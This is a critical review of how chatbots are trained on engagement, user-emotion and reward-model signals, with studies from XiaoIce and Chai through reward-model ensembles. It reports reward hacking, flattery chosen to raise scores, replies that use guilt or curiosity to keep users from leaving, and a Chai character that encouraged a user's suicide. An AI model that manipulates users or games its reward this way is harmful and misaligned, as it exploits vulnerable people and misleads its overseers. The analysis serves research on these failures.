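The 95% confidence intervals are plus or minus 1 to 2 points. The KL penalty clearly helped. Pessimism had no visible effect on the totals. Jaques and colleagues credit it with modest gains in fluency, but the fluency rating in their main experiment fell from 2.85 to 2.15. In 2019 they also tried using an ensemble as the reference for the penalty, averaging the word probabilities of several chatbots. The chatbot trained this way scored 14.4, about the same as with a single reference model.

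The first row matters most because every chatbot trained by reinforcement learning scored below the model it started from. The 2019 paper mentions this in a footnote, and the 2020 paper gives the figures.

### Mood, laughter and length

The policies learned what the researchers rewarded. With the first starting model, the KL-penalised bots drew more positive sentiment and more laughter from users than the untuned model did, but people thought less of the conversations.

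The bots in that table learned from a mixture of rewards. To find out which ones were useful, the researchers also trained bots on one reward at a time, always with the KL penalty, pessimism and the softened maximum:

| Reward | What earned it | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | – | 16.0 | 18.6 |
| Little repetition | the bot not repeating itself | 15.5 | – |
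| User sentiment | positive emotion in the user's answer | 14.4 | 15.4 |
| Questions | question words and question marks | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| Word similarity | sharing words with the user's message | 14.6 | – |
| Manual votes | users' clicks on up and down arrows | 14.5 | 13.0 |
| Words elicited | long answers from the user | – | 13.7 |
| Conversation length | the number of turns | – | 13.6 |
| Laughter | "ha" and similar strings in the user's answer | 14.3 | 13.0 |
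| Similar meaning | closeness in meaning to the user's message | 12.9 | 12.4 |
| Bot sentiment | positive emotion in the bot's own reply | 12.1 | – |

None of these rewards improved the ratings. Discouraging repetition came closest, but its result was indistinguishable from no training. That it came closest fits the researchers' explanation for the mixed-reward bots, whose largest loss was in diversity. They suspect that those bots settled on the narrow range of conversations that had earned high rewards in a small dataset.

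Jaques and colleagues conclude that signals such as sentiment work better as rewards than manual votes, because users rarely bother to vote. Only their results with the second starting model support this. With the first, the chatbot rewarded for votes scored 14.5 and the one rewarded for sentiment scored 14.4.

The length reward may have failed because of how it was computed. In a conversation of $N$ utterances, utterance $n$ received $\gamma^{N-n}N$. With $N = 20$ and the discount of 0.5 used elsewhere, the nineteenth utterance receives 10 and the tenth receives 0.02. The largest rewards therefore went to whatever the bot said just before the user left. A poor result for this formula isn't good evidence about conversation length as a goal, which companies pursue for commercial reasons.

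The 2019 program measured laughter, which was rare, by counting occurrences of "ha" in the user's answer. If it counted letters and not whole words, "what?" and "that" would have scored too. The bot trained on this reward became extremely supportive and cheerful rather than funny. All the bots trained on users' reactions in 2019 moved in this direction. When a user began a conversation by asking one of them what was up, it replied "i'm so happy that you're not alone", and the user thanked it. A kind remark like this earns the sentiment reward even if it has nothing to do with the person, much like the compliments from Google's mixture-of-experts chatbot.

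Jaques and colleagues observed this shift and did not regard it as a failure, arguing that some applications need a polite and positive chatbot even if some users then think less of the conversation. That is a fair argument for a customer service line, but it changes the reward from a proxy for good conversation to a way of enforcing a style that the developer chose for other reasons.

### Animal facts on the Google Assistant

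Both of these projects used paid judges. *Dynamic Planning in Open-Ended Dialogue using Reinforcement Learning* instead reports a test on ordinary Google Assistant users who had asked something about an animal, such as how a lion sounds.

Like MILABOT, the system has many sources of text and one trained selector, which the Google team call a dialogue manager. MILABOT's selector picked a finished reply, whereas this manager builds one in steps:

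1. Content providers propose up to 30 next sentences, including facts, sounds, quizzes and questions.
2. The manager picks the one with the highest action value and adds it to the reply.
3. The providers propose again, given what the reply now contains, until the manager judges it complete, usually after one to four sentences.
4. Another model fuses the sentences, so that two facts about a lion's weight and height become one sentence.

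The reward came from a dozen paid raters rather than from users. The raters held about 20,000 conversations with an earlier version and scored each of its sentences from −3 to 7, giving negative scores to sentences that ignored a question, repeated something or were unrelated to the conversation. The earlier manager had learned to pick the sentence with the best immediate score, while the new managers learned to maximise the sum of scores over the conversation. Because the new managers learned offline, some versions included a conservative penalty, which keeps values low for sentences that the earlier manager would rarely have chosen.

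The live test ran in December 2021 and January 2022, with eight new managers and the earlier one as the control. Before it began, raters held 200 conversations with each manager and scored them on the same scale. Three of the eight show the pattern:

| | Q-learning | Q-learning, conservative | Conservative, language encoder retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters' score (control: 5.67) | 5.17 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
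| Conversation length | +30% | +3.6% | −0.7% |
| Cooperative answers to the bot's questions | +8% | −20% | −8% |
| Uncooperative answers | +112% | +75% | +41% |
| Thanks and praise | +32% | +42% | −6% |
| "Stop", "shut up" and the like | −18% | −7% | +27% |

The raters liked the first manager least, but it had the longest conversations with real users. The raters' favourite did slightly worse with users than the control. The Google team suggest that noisy ratings explain part of the reversal, but with 200 conversations each, a gap of 1.36 points is about seven standard errors. They also suggest, more convincingly, that raters judge replies one at a time and keep talking after an awkward moment, while users leave. The raters' favourite also discounted later rewards most heavily, which made it cautious and, in the team's view, boring.

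Google deployed the first manager because it did best on engagement. This choice depended on the measure, since the conservative version drew more thanks and much higher scores from raters but hardly lengthened conversations.

A bot could earn engagement without helping, for example by asking a user who wanted to hear a lion whether they would like to hear a penguin next. The deployed manager ended 20% more of its turns with questions, and users' refusals more than doubled. The paper also reports that the share of cooperative answers fell by 9.5%. These figures imply that for every 100 answers the old manager got, about 89 were cooperative and 11 were refusals, while the new one got about 96 cooperative answers and 23 refusals. Nearly two thirds of the additional answers were therefore refusals, and every refusal makes the conversation longer.

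The Google team noticed the refusals and defended them, arguing that the bot takes risks to find out what the user wants and that a "no" helps it choose the next subject. The rise in thanks and the fall in complaints support this view, since a bot that merely pestered people should have had the opposite effect. However, users made such remarks only about a tenth as often as they gave other answers, and the paper gives no confidence intervals for the live results. Some of the 30% difference in length could also reflect the threshold for ending a conversation. The assistant ended a conversation itself when the manager's score for its best reply was too low, and managers trained to predict different sums of rewards don't score on the same scale.

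### Emotions of simulated users

Language models can now simulate users and report a feeling after every reply, which provides a reward at any scale. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gave a simulated user a personality, a situation, a goal and a hidden intention. After each reply, the simulator reasons about how it would make this person feel and updates an emotion score from 0 to 100. The reward is the final score divided by 100.

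The Tencent team trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 500 such situations, in conversations of up to ten turns. Its average final emotion score rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far larger commercial model, and its mathematics and coding scores hardly changed. But the same language model, DeepSeek-V3, simulated the users in both training and testing, so the result shows that the policy learned to score well with this simulator. The same policy scored 59.6 with a simulated user who was more reserved and harder to satisfy.

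The simulator gave higher scores for praise and empathy. Deep empathy became more than eight times as frequent, praise rose markedly, and advice stayed rare. On a scale from −5 (solutions) to +5 (empathy), the model moved from −4.5 to about +4. Wang and colleagues describe this as a move from shallow solutions to genuine empathy, and they count advice among the "low-effort shortcuts" that the reward discourages. But someone who is upset because rent is due tomorrow might want advice, and telling them how bravely they are coping could raise the score without helping them pay the rent.

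The team argue that their model is not hacking the reward, because its scores rose before its replies grew longer. That timing rules out padding as the explanation, but not flattery. Two other findings support their argument, though neither shows that a real person would be better off the next day. The model came to give little advice, but the advice it still gave improved the simulated user's mood, whereas its advice had previously worsened it. Earlier work also found that the simulator's scores correlate with established psychological measures of empathy.

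*All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) applies emotional rewards to practical requests. The chatbot writes several replies to the same message, and a simulator predicts the user's next message and emotion for each. A reply earns a reward only if its predicted emotion is better than those of the alternatives. If three replies have predicted emotion scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, only the third earns a reward. MILABOT's learned reward gave a bland reply credit because the conversation was already going well. Comparing replies to the same message removes that fault, but it doesn't help if the simulator scores the wrong reply highest.

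One person's needs also change within a conversation. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a user who first needs reassurance, then understanding, and finally practical guidance, and it criticises rewards that apply the same written criteria on every turn. It also calls empathetic dialogue inherently "non-verifiable", whereas the V in RLVER stands for "verifiable". The two descriptions are compatible because anyone can check how the simulator arrived at a score of 79, even though there is no correct answer for how the person should have felt.

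## Chatbots selected for engagement on the Chai platform

Google's team used engagement to choose among finished dialogue managers. Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with characters that other users have designed, trained a reward model to predict engagement from single replies. Two of the company's papers describe this method and report Chai's own measurements of its effect on live users. The company released its models, but outsiders can't repeat the experiments on its users.

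### XiaoIce's turns per session

Microsoft had already made long conversations a goal for XiaoIce, a chatbot it launched in China in May 2014. By July 2018, XiaoIce had 660 million active users. In *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) give its objective as conversation-turns per session, the average number of turns in one sitting. They treat chatting as a two-level decision problem. A top-level policy picks one of more than 230 skills, such as telling a story or booking a ticket, and that skill picks the replies. The reward is the number of turns.

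In practice, people did much of the optimising. The XiaoIce team worked by trial and error, released a new skill nearly every week, and left joint training of the whole system by reinforcement learning to future work. The average session grew from 5 turns in 2014 to 23 in August 2016, then stayed there for two years. Conversations between people averaged 9 turns in the team's own study. The growth can't be attributed to any single feature, because XiaoIce also gained image and voice features and expanded to Japan and the United States in those first two years.

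Zhou and colleagues knew that a bot can game this target. One that keeps asking users what they mean may lengthen the current session but discourage them from coming back. The team therefore averaged over one to six months, which they thought would remove most such tricks. But a user who gives up on the bot doesn't lower this average, because it includes only sessions that took place. Only the team's other measure, the number of active users, would fall.

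A count of turns also doesn't show whether the user wanted company or was kept awake. One of the paper's sample conversations begins with a user who is exhausted after waiting for a late train and says good night. XiaoIce answers "But I am not sleepy yet", and they go on for more than thirty turns. The user had recently broken up with her boyfriend and tells XiaoIce that she is glad it is there, so she may well have preferred talking to sleeping, but the reward would have been the same if she hadn't.

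The longest text conversation on record with XiaoIce lasted 29 hours and 33 minutes. Its team set a 30-minute timeout on sessions to protect users' health, and they discuss the risk that people become addicted or talk to nobody else. The timeout limits the length of each session but doesn't change XiaoIce's target.

### Labels from what users do next

In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) started from GPT-J, an open language model with six billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on novels and other literature because ordinary conversation data had made it bland. They consider engagement and entertainment the critical property of a social chatbot. To train for it without paying people to rank replies, they based their labels on what users did after reading a reply.

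The continuation label counts a reply as good if the user sends at least $K$ more messages after it. In a conversation with $N$ replies, reply $i$ gets

$$y_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } i \le N-K, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

(The paper's formula puts one reply in both classes, evidently by mistake.) Under the retry label, a reply is bad if the user pressed the app's button to ask for another version of it, and good otherwise. Under the combined label, a reply is good only if both the continuation and retry labels are good. In a conversation of six replies where $K = 2$ and the user retried the second reply, the continuation labels are 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, the retry labels are 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, and the combined labels are 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0.

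A smaller language model, GPT-2, learns to predict the label from the reply and the recent conversation. GPT-J then writes four replies, and best-of-N selection picks the one GPT-2 scores highest. This optimises the learned reward without updating the chatbot's weights. Irvine and colleagues describe the method as a first step towards reinforcement learning. It optimises only weakly, since choosing the best of four can make any given reply at most four times as frequent.

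Even so, with 12 million training examples, the continuation reward raised the average length of conversations by 50.9% over the same chatbot without a reward model, and the retry reward raised it by 20.6%. Ten times as much training data added about 11 percentage points, while a reward model ten times as large added about 5. The team stayed with four candidates, although choosing among sixteen lengthened conversations by another 13.6%. Sixteen candidates took four times as much computation, and one extra second of delay in replying shortened conversations by 3%.

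Explicit ratings were less useful for this purpose. The app asks users to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars, and 84.3% of the ratings are four stars. Reward models trained on these ratings lengthened conversations by 1% to 10%. The paper is unfinished in places (one result reads "a further X% improvement"), so its exact figures deserve some caution.

The continuation label ignores why a user stopped. The last $K$ replies of every conversation are labelled bad, whether the user was bored, fell asleep or, on a free account, reached the limit of 70 messages a day. Courteous goodbyes usually fall among these replies, so the reward model is likely to learn that they are bad.

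### Longer conversations or more returning users

The most informative experiment ran for thirty days. New users got either the plain chatbot or one of three versions with a reward model, each trained on a different label. The changes relative to the plain chatbot were:

| Label that the reward model predicts | Conversation length | Retry rate | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User goes on writing | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% ± 4.4 |
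| User does not retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% ± 4.5 |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% ± 4.5 |

Rewarding continuation produced much longer conversations than rewarding the absence of retries, but only half the gain in retention. The paper doesn't define its margins of error. If they are standard errors, the retention gap between these two versions is two to three standard errors and probably real, while the combined label's lead over the retry label is only about one and could be chance.

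If the company wants people to come back, the retry label is the better of the first two rewards. If it wants as many messages as possible, the continuation label appears better. Multiplying the two gains gives a rough estimate of the increase in messages, assuming that returning users start equally many conversations under each version. By this estimate, the continuation label yields 39% more messages per original user on day 30, the retry label 29% more, and the combined label 52% more. Neither of Chai's papers measures whether users benefit.

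The retry reward can't have improved retention most by preventing more retries, because the retry rate fell by about the same amount in all three versions. Retention and conversation length may diverge partly because, when a reward keeps casual users who would otherwise have left, their short conversations lower the average.

The length figures also cover only conversations of up to 100 messages. On one day in October 2022, half of Chai's 531,044 conversations had ten messages or fewer, but roughly 500 had more than 5,000. Leaving out very long conversations is sensible, because a few of them would make the average too erratic to compare versions. But a reward that extends a conversation from 90 messages to 110 then removes it from the average and so lowers the score. The longest conversations, which worried XiaoIce's developers, don't affect the measure.

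### Three chatbots taking random turns

Irvine and colleagues also tried the same reward model on Pygmalion, a version of GPT-J that other developers had fine-tuned, and it lengthened conversations by about as much as it had with Chai's own version. Chai could therefore use it with several chatbots and combine them.

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Blending Is All You Need*, did this with Pygmalion, another Chai model of six billion parameters, and Vicuna, which has 13 billion. Their ensemble, Blended, draws one of the three at random on each turn, with equal probability, and that member alone writes the reply. If $h$ is the conversation so far and $\theta_n$ is member $n$, the probability of reply $r$ is

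$$P(r \mid h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} P(r \mid h; \theta_n), \qquad N = 3.$$

This rule needs to run only one member per turn, unlike rules that vote on replies or compare them. The members still influence each other, which Lu and colleagues call collaboration, because $h$ contains replies that the other two wrote. A member that tends to be dull may have to continue a story that a livelier one began.

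The researchers compared Blended with its members and with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which they say has 175 billion parameters. Each group of new users talked to only one of these systems for thirty days. Each group had at least 10,000 users according to the paper's text, but 5,000 according to a figure caption. The text and caption are also inconsistent about whether the graphs show day 20 or day 30. On the day shown, Blended had the highest engagement and retention of all the systems, including GPT-3.5.

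To summarise the whole month, the team divided each system's retention on day $k$ by Pygmalion's and fitted a straight line to the logarithms:

$$\log q(k) = \Delta\zeta + \Delta\beta \log k.$$

The intercept $\Delta\zeta$ describes how the system compares with Pygmalion at the start, and a higher slope $\Delta\beta$ means the system loses users more slowly than Pygmalion does. Engagement was fitted in the same way.

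| System | Engagement, start | Engagement, slope | Retention, start | Retention, slope | Computing per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pygmalion (baseline) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Chai model | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Vicuna | 0.1 | 0.0 | −0.4 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| Blended | 1.7 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.5 | 1.4 | – | 0.3 | 29.2 |

Vicuna lost many users at the beginning but held on to the rest better than any other system, including Blended, as measured by the retention slope. Lu and colleagues estimate that Vicuna would need about a year to catch up with Blended, but the table's coefficients don't support this. They make the two lines cross on about day 32 if the logarithms are to base ten, and on day 4 or 5 if they are natural logarithms. Rounding could delay the base-ten crossing to seven months at most. Unless the columns use different scales, Vicuna may have caught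 up near the end of the test.

The engagement result partly reflects retention. The paper describes engagement as the average time spent per visiting user, but its formula averages over everyone in the original group, including people who have stopped using the app. A chatbot that keeps more users therefore scores higher on engagement even if each visiting user spends no more time on the app.

The comparison with GPT-3.5 is also uneven. All three members of Blended choose their replies with the engagement reward model, and the paper describes no such selection for GPT-3.5. Comparing Blended with its own members is fairer because they used the reward model too. Blended beat each of them on engagement by a wide margin, so mixing them seems to have helped.

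Variety is a plausible explanation, because a small model tends to repeat itself and switching to another member breaks the pattern. Lu and colleagues instead credit the members' different strengths. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it has no control that adds variety in another way, such as making one member's word choices more random.

Each of the three chatbots in Blended already sends the reply that the reward model scores highest for engagement, so choosing among them at random still optimizes for engagement. Blending also raised retention, although none of the reward model's labels records whether a user comes back. But retention is itself a form of engagement, and Chai chose the labels because it expected them to go with retention. The increase is not evidence that users benefited more.

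The team next proposed replacing the random draw with a learned gate that would pick the member with the most engaging next reply, using signals such as retries as training data. The combination rule would then be optimized for engagement too.

### A reported death and the company's response

In 2023 the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported that a man had died by suicide after six weeks of conversations with a Chai character called Eliza. Belga News Agency's *'We will live as one in heaven'* describes him as a father of two in his thirties and reports that his widow was convinced he would still be alive without the chatbot. According to the AI Incident Database's *'He Would Still Be Here'* (2023), a copy of an article by Vice, he had become increasingly anxious about global warming and isolated from family and friends. In chat logs his widow supplied, Eliza told him that he loved it more than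 his wife. According to his widow and the logs, it also encouraged him to kill himself.

No one has shown that Chai's engagement training caused this. It isn't clear from the press accounts which reward model, if any, selected Eliza's replies, and the man was in distress before he began. A chatbot fine-tuned on fiction could also declare its love without any reward for engagement. But Chai's co-founder Thomas Rianlan told Vice that it would be wrong to blame the makers of GPT-J, because "all the optimisation towards being more emotional, fun and engaging" was his company's work. A despairing man who keeps returning for six weeks still counts as a success on both conversation length and retention, whatever the cause of the replies.

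The company responded by adding a message for users who mention suicide. The Markup's *In AI We Don't Trust* (2023) quotes it as "If you have suicidal thoughts, do not hesitate to seek help." Vice tested the app after the change and found that it still gave dangerous information when explicitly asked for it.

Lu, Korshuk and colleagues (2023) described Chai's broader safeguards that June in *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework*. They write that the company tests each new character on thousands of logged conversations and rejects it if a classifier finds its replies unsafe. They measure safety by the share of words in real conversations that appear on a list covering hate speech, self-harm, sexual content and violence. This share fell after updates in June 2022, October 2022 and March 2023, and they conclude that the model is safe to deploy.

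The word count is a poor proxy for this kind of harm. It would probably miss Eliza's statement to the man that they would live together "in paradise", but it might well count words in a reply that mentions suicide while urging a user to seek help. The framework also keeps using users' ratings to update the reward, so it adds filters but keeps engagement as the target.

Chai evaluated even moderation by its effect on retention. In *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight*, Lu, Korshuk and colleagues (2023) found that a moderate amount can raise retention, while heavy-handed moderation seemed to spoil the experience. If this is right, the company has a commercial reason to moderate up to a point. But a safeguard that protected a few vulnerable users and slightly annoyed everyone else would fail a test based on retention.

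### Goodbyes, and engagement tests since 2024

Chai's papers describe its methods only up to early 2024, so they don't show how it trains its chatbots in 2025 and 2026. Outside researchers have examined the app's behaviour since then. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o pose as a user, exchange four messages with a companion app and say goodbye. They did this 200 times with each of six apps and looked for replies that used guilt, curiosity or pressure to keep the user from leaving.

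Chai's characters did so in 27 cases, or 13.5%, the lowest rate among the five apps that did it at all. The rate was 26.5% for Character.ai, 31% for Replika, 57% for Talkie and 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs for users' wellness, never did. The audit can't show whether engagement training causes such replies, but Chai's low rate doesn't suggest that its published method made it worse than its rivals.

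The researchers also tested the effect of these replies by having 1,161 American adults chat with the researchers' own chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. People sent an average of 0.23 more messages when the chatbot simply said goodbye, 3.6 when it said it wanted to tell them one more thing, and 1.6 when it acted out grabbing them by the arm. Curiosity and anger helped explain the extra messages, but enjoyment did not. The researchers read 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, and in three quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave.

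Under Chai's continuation label, the plain goodbye would usually count as a bad reply and the promise of one more thing as a good one. With $K = 1$, a user who answered the grab with "weirdo..." would also count as engaged.

In a further experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that the same tactics made people more inclined to stop using the app. One possible explanation for the result of Chai's thirty-day test is therefore that rewarding continuation favours some replies that prolong a chat but lead users to leave within a month. The retry label would not reward those replies for prolonging the chat, and it would penalise them whenever users pressed the retry button. Checking this would require reading the replies that each reward model selected, which the published results don't include.

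Other developers still judge chatbots by engagement, even where it isn't the training reward. *PaRT* (2025) describes a chatbot that raises topics on its own initiative. In a seven-day A/B test, its conversations lasted an average of 362 seconds, compared with 297 for a chatbot that waits for the user, which the paper presents as a success. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports A/B tests of every model update on a chatbot in commercial use. The main measures are engagement breadth, which depends on whether users engage at all in a given period, and engagement depth, which is how much they engage if they do.

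Reporting breadth and depth separately would have exposed the conflict Chai found between retention and conversation length. But a developer who keeps the best-scoring updates is still selecting for engagement, much as XiaoIce's team did by hand. The heaviest users contribute most to both measures, and *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained companionship with chatbots to lower well-being.

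## Ensembles of reward models

Blended has three chatbots and one reward model, which picks among each chatbot's drafts. An ensemble of reward models does the reverse, with several reward models scoring one chatbot's drafts. Developers try this because training a policy against a single reward model tends to favor replies that the model overrates, as does best-of-N selection. If a second model doesn't overrate the same replies, combining the two scores should remove some of the error.

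### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

Most reward models learn from comparisons in which a rater prefers one reply to a prompt $x$, written $y^+$, to another, $y^-$. The standard assumption, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, is that the probability of this choice depends only on the difference between the replies' scores:

$$P(y^+ \text{ preferred}) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

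Training adjusts the network that computes $r$ to minimise the Bradley–Terry loss,

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)\right].$$

If the model scores the preferred reply one point higher than the other, the loss on that pair is 0.31. If it scores the preferred reply one point lower, the loss is 1.31, and the correction to the scores is nearly three times as strong.

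Because the loss depends only on differences between scores, adding five points to the score of every reply to a given prompt leaves it unchanged. This is harmless for a single model, since best-of-N compares replies to the same prompt, but *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that it matters for some ensembles. If one member's scores for a prompt are all five points below the others', that member alone determines which reply has the highest minimum score. The paper therefore adds a small penalty, $\eta\,(r(x,y^+) + r(x,y^-))^2$, which pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero and so makes the members' scores comparable.

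### Overoptimisation against a gold model

In their overoptimisation experiments, Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, because collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive. The gold model had six billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs of replies. They then trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels.

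Best-of-N selection moves the policy by a KL distance of $\log N - (N-1)/N$. That is 0.6 for Chai's four candidates, 5.9 for a thousand and 10 for 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula for their best-of-N curve using data up to a thousand candidates, then ran the experiment with 60,000 as a test of its predictions, which held up. For reinforcement learning a different curve fitted better:

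$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $d$ is again the square root of the KL distance, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. On this curve the gold score is back where it started at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak, compared with twice the distance for best-of-N. The decline is more gradual, but reinforcement learning also travels much further from the original policy.

Larger proxies and more comparisons both raised the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

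Ordinary noise can't explain the decline in the gold score. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus an independent error, and the gold score and the error are normally distributed with equal variance. When a policy gains two points on the proxy, its gold score then rises by one point on average, and the other point is error. The gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score, but it never falls. Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors must either have a different distribution or be of another kind, such as errors that appear only when replies become unusual. This is a reason for caution about ensembles, because averaging works best against ordinary noise.

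Training without a reward model doesn't avoid overoptimisation. Direct alignment methods train the policy on the comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also describes these methods well, with GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of quality. A correction for length didn't remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

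### Mean, minimum and variance penalty

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores $r_1, \dots, r_k$ that $k$ reward models give a reply:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i} r_i, \qquad R_{\text{min}} = \min_i r_i, \qquad R_{\text{var}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \left(r_i - R_{\text{mean}}\right)^2.$$

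The third subtracts a multiple of the variance, so a reply loses points when the members disagree about it. Suppose three reward models score three replies to a user who asked for an opinion on a business plan. The first reply is plain and correct, the second exploits a quirk of one model, and the third flatters the user in a way that all three models overrate.

| Reply | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
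|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and correct | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.6 | 0.63 |
| Exploits a quirk | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.77 | 0.1 | 0.39 |
| Flattering | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.93 | 0.9 | 0.93 |

If only the first two replies are available, the mean picks the exploit because one model's high score outweighs the other two scores. The minimum picks the correct reply, as does the variance penalty if $\lambda$ is above about 0.18. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the exploit still scores higher, 0.69 to 0.63.

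Once the flattering reply is available, all three rules pick it. The models disagree about it no more than they do about the correct reply, so the variance penalty lowers both scores by the same 0.001 points. The minimum rule would have rejected the flattering reply only if at least one model had scored it below 0.6.

Taking the minimum can also be too conservative, as Coste and colleagues acknowledge. A reply with scores of 1.5, 1.4 and 0.3 might be excellent and the third score wrong, but the minimum still ranks it below the plain reply.

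### Five reward models against one

Coste and colleagues repeated Gao's experiment with openly available models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the gold model had 7 billion, and the proxies had between 7 million and 1.3 billion. Each ensemble had five members, all fine-tuned from the same language model on the same data. They differed only in the order of the training examples and in the random starting weights of the final layer, which turns the network's output into a score.

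Human raters often disagree with each other in a quarter of cases or more. To imitate this, the team made a second version of the data with 25% of the gold model's labels reversed.

Under best-of-N with up to 12,500 candidates, all three rules beat a single reward model. Final gold scores were up to about 30% higher with clean labels and 75% higher with noisy ones (70% in the abstract). With noisy labels, taking the mean still led to overoptimisation, but taking the minimum or penalising variance did not.

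Those percentages make the gains sound larger than they were. The team also checked how often the ensemble's answer to a prompt had a higher gold score than a single reward model's answer. With noisy labels, the results were:

| Optimisation and size of each reward model | Mean | Mean minus variance |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N, 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Best-of-N, 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% |
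| Best-of-N, 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, 7 million | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 63.1% |

The 75% improvement came from the 44-million-parameter models, which won 58% of comparisons, against the 50% expected by chance. Simply averaging the reward models' scores provides most of the gain under best-of-N. Penalising disagreement between them matters more under reinforcement learning, where the policy has more time to find a reply that one reward model overrates.

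The variance among the members' scores fits this explanation. It grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean of the noisy models, which suggests that the policy was moving towards replies that only some of them scored highly. With a variance penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$, the variance grew by about 20%.

The ensembles did not stop overoptimisation under reinforcement learning by themselves. When a KL penalty of 0.01 was added, both the minimum and the variance penalty kept the gold score from falling, without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2 to prevent the decline, and this also held back much of the improvement. Adding members beyond about four or five brought little further benefit.

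The paper prints some of the trained policies' answers. Asked for the closest airport to Seattle, the policy trained on one reward model wrote a long paragraph that kept repeating that the airport was a major hub. The ensemble policies repeated themselves less but misplaced the Seattle–Tacoma airport, which is roughly 14 miles south of the city centre. The one trained with the minimum put it about 43 miles away, and the one trained with the variance penalty put it about 70 miles east of the city and reachable by ferry. Coste and colleagues describe the conservative methods' answers as strong. The answers are better written, but reward models this small presumably can't detect a wrong distance, even in an ensemble of five.

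The experiment was also favourable to ensembles because the labels were reversed at random, so the errors didn't consistently favour any kind of reply. Real raters' mistakes may consistently favour some kinds of reply, such as confident answers, and every member would then learn the same preference. The gold model can't be used to detect this, because it also learned from human preferences, and the experiment counts whatever its raters overrated as true quality.

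### Errors that all members share

Eisenstein and colleagues used comparisons made by people for two of their three tasks. They also made their reward models more diverse than Coste's by varying the pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a language model learns from general text. They pretrained five models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Each model had a different random seed, which gave it different starting weights and a different sample of text. They then fine-tuned each model five times for each task, which produced 25 reward models per task and size.

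In the dialogue task, the reward models scored possible next turns in a conversation between a person and an assistant. The other two tasks were summarising Reddit posts and writing summaries that agree with their source. The 25 models seemed almost interchangeable on familiar data. In the dialogue task, the largest ones predicted raters' choices 69.2% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points. But when two models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 new replies, they disagreed more than half the time.

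The team compared ensembles of five separately pretrained models with ensembles whose members shared pretraining. For Reddit summaries at the largest size, those selected by best-of-N with a single reward model beat the original policy's 85.3% of the time on average. Using the mean score of an ensemble raised this to 87.3% with shared pretraining and 90% with separate pretraining.

The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, so it may have shared the ensembles' errors. The team therefore also used PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on those comparisons. PaLM 2 also rated the ensembles above single models, but its ratings showed more reward hacking under reinforcement learning than the larger reward model's did. For dialogue with 32 candidates, its ratings of the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly, though both beat single reward models.

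The best combination rule also differed from Coste's. The mean was usually at or near the top, and the minimum was generally worse. The size of the reward models may explain this. In Eisenstein's results, the cautious rules were slightly ahead for Reddit summaries at the smaller sizes, and most of Coste's reward models were smaller still and were trained on deliberately corrupted labels. Cautious rules help with large errors made by individual models, and small models trained on bad labels make more of these.

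Separate pretraining made outright overoptimisation rare, but Eisenstein and colleagues found habits that no ensemble prevented:

- **Dialogue:** answers in the form of a list rose to about half of all answers, from roughly 8% in the human comparison data.
- **Reddit summaries:** the summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post.
- **Factual summaries:** the summaries became short and left out numbers, presumably because a summary that claims little is seldom wrong.

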